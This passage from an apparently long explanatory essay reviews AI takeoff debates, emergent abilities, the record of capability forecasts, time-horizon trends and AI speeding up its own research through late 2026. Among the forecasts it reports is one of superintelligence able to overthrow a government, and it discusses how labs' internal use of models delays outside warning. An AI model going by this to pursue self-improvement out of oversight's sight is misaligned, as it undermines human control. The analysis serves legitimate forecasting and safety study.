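His guess about size is harder to check, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. Later models also learned from more and better text, so a modern model of GPT-3's size that translated well would show that the size was sufficient, but not that GPT-3 already had the ability in 2020.

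The guess has little bearing on takeoff. Yudkowsky explicitly left open whether translation would improve suddenly or in many small steps, and Christiano said that good translation from a model of that size wouldn't surprise him. Yudkowsky also pointed out that flawless translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. AI could therefore surpass professional translators without much effect on world output, and Christiano's test would not detect the change.

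### Generality, abruptness and concentration

Any one of these three claims could be true without the other two: that a single system will have many skills, that it will pass human ability suddenly, and that one project will get far ahead of the others. People often treat them as a single claim.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does broad ability come from? | Many specific tools and much knowledge | A few insights that apply widely | Steady improvement of methods that already work |
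| How abruptly does AI pass people? | Through many small steps, most likely | Possibly within days or hours | Over years, then faster and faster |
| Does one project get far ahead? | Unlikely | Quite possible | Unlikely |

Broad gains are most directly evidence about generality. They show that developers can put many skills into one model without designing a separate system for each, which counts against the expectation that specialised systems would stay ahead. They don't show that a few insights produced those skills, since shared abilities, broad training text and work on chosen domains could each produce the same breadth.

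Whether progress was abrupt depends less on how many skills improved than on how each one improved over time. In 2021 Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He predicted a series of poor coding assistants, each a little better than the last, while Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if such tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Contest programming followed something like Christiano's path, since models took about four and a half years to go from the middle of the human entrants to the top. That was faster than in Go, but much slower than a jump within weeks.

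Continuous progress was faster than Christiano expected in at least one area. He wrote in the 2021 exchange that methods known at the time would steadily improve skills such as proving theorems, but would not reach human-level performance within five years. Models earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Someone could defend the forecast by counting later training methods as new, but it still shows that a person can correctly expect continuous progress while underestimating its speed.

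The same record partly counts against Yudkowsky's early analysis. Laboratories have built models that surpass the best human contestants in two fields, and no sudden explosion followed. But his claim was about a mind generally more capable than people, and models were still much weaker at long computer tasks than at contest problems. By 2021 he was also saying that his more confident predictions applied only after AI had passed human-like ability, so gradual gains before that point can neither confirm nor refute them.

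Hanson's remaining doubts also concern more than skill. *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quotes him as saying that a runaway system would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems and be a full agent with its own plans. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he compares AI to firms, which he regards as a kind of superintelligence that improves only slowly. A model can pass many exams without being able to manage such coordination problems or act as a full agent, so broad test scores don't answer his doubts.

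Yudkowsky's case for danger has come to rely less on sudden takeoff. *IABIED*, a review of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes the book as an attempt to adopt a much broader picture than their earlier one.

Whether one project gets far ahead depends on money and on how easily ideas spread, and broad gains are little evidence about either. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals less than two months of progress at the index's recent pace. Two Chinese companies were the first to get official full marks at the Olympiad. These results fit Hanson's expectation that shared designs would keep competitors close, but they can't show how far ahead a laboratory's unreleased models may be.

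Pooled budgets favour large companies, so a few firms may lead in most skills at once. This kind of concentration is very different from a small group holding a decisive secret.

### Byrnes: a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the smooth progress of language models is weak evidence about takeoff. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, whatever training developers add. He expects a different learning method to reach it, and to cross the human range much faster than language models have.

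Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer part, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he thinks it works more or less as one learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a small genome, yet humans learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to the brain's design. He concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

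He also explains why language models would be a poor guide to how fast such an AI would improve. They imitate human writing, so they quickly reach useful levels in many skills but struggle to go much beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. Most of the effort would come before it could do anything impressive, and a method that could reach human understanding could surpass it with little extra work.

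Byrnes estimated that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. He thought training could need about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, and perhaps only a single gaming graphics card. He guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Critics replied that a simple idea can still take years to develop. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but developing current models took many years of research. Early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient, and developers would run them at great expense in large data centres long before they could run on a single graphics card. Developers could also combine these early versions with language models or train them on human examples, which would make progress smoother.

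Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He thinks a person who automatically repeated what others said in the same situation would learn less well than one who stopped to ask what they meant. His critics answered that people do learn from watching others, and that a machine could use far more human examples than any person ever sees. Evolution also had to build the brain through steps that were each useful in some way, which suggests that partial versions can work. But a researcher who copied the brain piece by piece might find that nothing worked until the last important piece was in place.

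Go provides some numbers for this dispute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, while its total computation less than tripled. The most detailed reply to Byrnes cautions that a single run can exaggerate the speed, and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. At a growth rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute would increase that much in about 15 to 25 months.

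That delay would give no protection if the new method first worked on a few graphics cards, because a laboratory with a large data centre could multiply its computation by 300 almost at once. The delay would matter if the first working version already used the whole data centre, as the critics expect. One of the main disagreements is therefore about the scale at which a new method first becomes useful, which can't be settled from the record of language models.

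Byrnes claims that imitation has a natural ceiling. The open problems that models solved in 2026 show that this ceiling did not stop them in mathematics, where they could also learn from checkable answers. Byrnes's example of what language models could not do was to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. That would take years of decisions that can't be checked quickly, so success at proofs is only weak evidence about whether models could build such a company.

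## Whether the broad gains were a jump, and what they imply for AI research

The same improvement can look gradual on one measure and sudden on another. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of correct steps rises from 8 to 9.5. But its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%, so a model that was nearly useless for the task becomes fairly useful.

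If mistakes are independent and each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. The effect is larger for longer tasks:

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |

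The last column, $\ln 0.5/\ln p$, is a simple version of the time horizon. It rises fivefold when the share of correct steps rises only from 95% to 99%. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, GPT-3 scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but the largest version of PaLM did better. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the results of smaller models.

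Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3-family models by how far each was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

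Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose a category. Du and colleagues later found that their thresholds in pretraining loss remained when they used a continuous score based on the probabilities the model gave to each option.

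Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.34 gets no credit if a wrong one has 0.36, and full credit if the most likely wrong one has 0.33. To forecast scores, researchers would have to predict how the probabilities of all the options change as models grow.

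Some learning is sudden. Gu and colleagues' models learned almost none of the invented biographies until the biographies' share of the training text passed a threshold. But a professional exam draws on many facts and procedures, and sudden gains on each can add up to a smooth curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that much smaller models could beat guessing on MMLU after a little practice with the format, so part of the apparent jump on that test came from models learning the format after they already knew some of the material.

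An all-or-nothing score is still the right one for many purposes. A program that crashes is little use to a customer even if 95% of its lines are correct. Usefulness can therefore jump even when the underlying ability improves gradually, and forecasters need to track both.

### Whether anyone foresaw the gains

In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated future scores on two benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* compares their forecasts with the results:

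| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH (contest problems) | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected 52% by 2025, so a result close to that came about three years early. Even their 2025 forecast had seemed too optimistic to Steinhardt, who wasn't sure 50% was plausible.

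Most of the gain on MATH came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. The Minerva paper was published a day before the deadline. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better methods. The warning was partly right, since Minerva used specialized training data, but the improvement came much sooner than it suggested.

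Forecasts then improved. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. However, superforecasters in a late-2022 tournament underestimated progress on both benchmarks.

Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, around 2026, but it did so in 2021. Progress in games and robotics was slower than they expected. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 still thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

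Forecasters can make such errors even when performance improves smoothly with computation, because they also have to predict how much computation developers will buy. In the late-2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computation and infrastructure has since exceeded 50 times that, although it covers much more than one training run.

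Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical trend, with no very large jumps. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which now looks too low.

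In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. Seven weeks later, a new model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. It may turn out to have been close, since in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, though on new and harder tasks.

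### The pace in late 2026

Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so a 27-hour horizon would become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Greenblatt put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, which implies that horizons grew only about 3.3-fold a year.

But a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose again, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A steadily improving model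 would therefore appear to jump ahead as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows fast progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and above the trend among earlier reasoning models. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. One model above the trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed, especially since a laboratory can choose when to release a model.

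Even steady progress on the index can look like a jump on a single benchmark. With a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, a 14-point index gain centred on the benchmark's difficulty raises a model's score from 19% to 81%. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same gain raises it only from 36% to 64%.

Results from inside laboratories are much less impressive than METR's time horizons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. If the agents had a 50% chance of finishing tasks of about three hours, their time horizon at OpenAI would be roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

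The gap looks larger at an 80% success standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. However, researchers may hand over harder tasks as their agents improve, which would make internal progress look slower than it is.

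### AI research as one more skill

AI researchers write programs, use mathematics, run experiments and decide what to try next. Models improve at many skills together, so one might expect models that already do well at programming and mathematics to reach human level at AI research soon afterwards. They could then speed up their own improvement. A chess engine couldn't do this, because playing better chess doesn't help anyone build a better engine.

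The process has partly begun. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

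Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI development will follow the same course as mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Models did this partly by persistently combining ideas from many fields, and Patel expects the same approach to work in AI research.

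A common objection is that models solve well-defined problems but don't come up with important new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and settling conjectures is only part of that. An AI laboratory mainly wants its models to perform better, so it would benefit from thousands of small improvements even if nobody learned anything deep from them.

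The comparison depends on whether AI research is easy to check. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) notes that it is easy to measure pretraining loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Better methods also tend to help in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

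But a result that is easy to measure may still take a lot of compute to obtain. A computer can check a written proof with little compute, whereas testing a new training method may require training a model, perhaps a large one. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so models may improve more slowly at choosing experiments than at proving theorems.

Models also seem weaker on tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the pattern in other skills, where progress has been fastest on checkable tasks.

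### How much AI already speeds up its own development

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI contributes to Anthropic's progress. Capabilities, measured on an internal version of the Epoch index, had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR considered an increase of 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

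Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could instead see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including models that Anthropic used internally makes the trend look like a lasting acceleration. Whether progress looks like a jump therefore depends partly on which models' data are available, as well as on the choice of score.

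If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by Cotra (2026), sets out the reasoning. If software improvements and additional training computation add $s$ and $c$ factors of ten a year to effective compute, and AI speeds up only the software part, then doubling the total requires software progress to increase by a factor of

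$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

With Epoch AI's best estimates of 1.0 for software and 0.7 for computation, the factor is 2.7. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experimental computation matter equally, with progress depending on the square root of their product, labour must become $2.7^2$, or about seven, times as effective.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today may be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times, though people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

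### Limits on the feedback loop

AI can speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by $e$, because better AI does more of the work. Suppose also that each doubling needs $d$ times as much effort as the last, because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes $d/e$ times as long as the one before.

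Suppose $d$ is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If $e$ is 2, the next two doublings take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating until the assumptions fail. If $e$ is 1.3, they take 6.9 and 8 months, and progress slows. A fairly small difference in how much each improvement in AI helps research therefore determines whether progress accelerates or slows, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

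Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines this loop. The METR findings suggest that better AI adds much more research labour than Davidson had thought. They also count against the strongest claims about computing limits, since progress apparently doubled without a similar acceleration in computation. But computing limits could still take effect later. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times the labour with the same computation for experiments gives only about 3.2 times the research effort. The gain would be smaller if labour can't easily replace experiments.

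Some inventions, such as the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scales, so small experiments understate their value. If many future improvements are like this, automated researchers would have to wait for large training runs, however quickly they think of new methods.

Slow experiments limit the gain even when there are enough chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for results and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. A lagging skill has a similar effect. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the project can become at most ten times faster. That would still be very fast progress, and the limit would rise if AI learned to do the remaining work.

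Davidson sees the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that a feedback loop would then keep progress accelerating. Even without that loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### Forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after the METR report. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved one forecast of when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the group's timelines had hardly changed.

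*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all its contributors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They had calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given that result a chance of less than 4%.

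The group's simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its main model gave a median of February 2027 when the researchers kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. That method puts a lot of weight on a few unusual simulations, because such an acceleration was very unlikely under the model. The forecast moved later when the researchers also required the simulations to match an estimate of 1.2 times for May. The main uncertainty in all these dates is that they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company.

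Other forecasts from that month vary widely:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Christiano | A one-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat less than an even chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 |
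| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation |

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's forecast, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Mowshowitz's own. Christiano had argued for continuous takeoff, but continuous progress can still be very fast.

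Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained the longer estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil doubts that better AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with fixed computation and little new outside data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that automated researchers would probably fix current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn. They disagree more about whether the feedback loop can overcome shortages of computation and data than about present skills.

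Erdil's dates also show why skill at AI research and full automation need not arrive together. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots doing simple physical tasks at roughly human speed, which would be a broad advance but far from doing every job.

### What broad gains do to early warning

When many skills improve together, a gain in one is a warning of gains in others. Moonshot's Kimi model became much better at hacking even without the material the company had removed, so a laboratory that sees a large gain in programming has reason to test for hacking too. But there may be little time between the gains. If AI research doubled the growth rate of effective compute, two skills that would have reached human level 1.7 years apart would reach it about ten months apart.

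Whole-task scores shorten the warning time further. Suppose a model gets each step of a dangerous ten-step task wrong 20% of the time, and that error rate halves every year. Its success rate on the whole task would rise from 11% to 35% after one year, 60% after two and 78% after three. A regulator who waited for a score of 50% would not be alerted until the second year, even though errors had been falling steadily. Counting completed steps would show the trend sooner.

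Tests can also become too easy just when they are most needed. Cotra's estimate of a 12-hour horizon in March had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly all of the tasks. New tasks take time to build, and people may need days or weeks to complete each one to provide a human baseline.

Outsiders learn of progress even later, because laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them. If those models speed up research, the public may not find out until the acceleration has gone on for months. The METR study shortened that delay at one company, but its redactions kept outsiders from judging much of the evidence.

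Testing models' judgement may give a more useful warning than another programming score, since judgement is one of the parts of AI research where models still lag. A count of useful AI-designed evaluations could stay at zero until just before a rapid rise. If researchers also graded the unsuccessful designs, their grades would show whether models were getting closer to designing useful ones.
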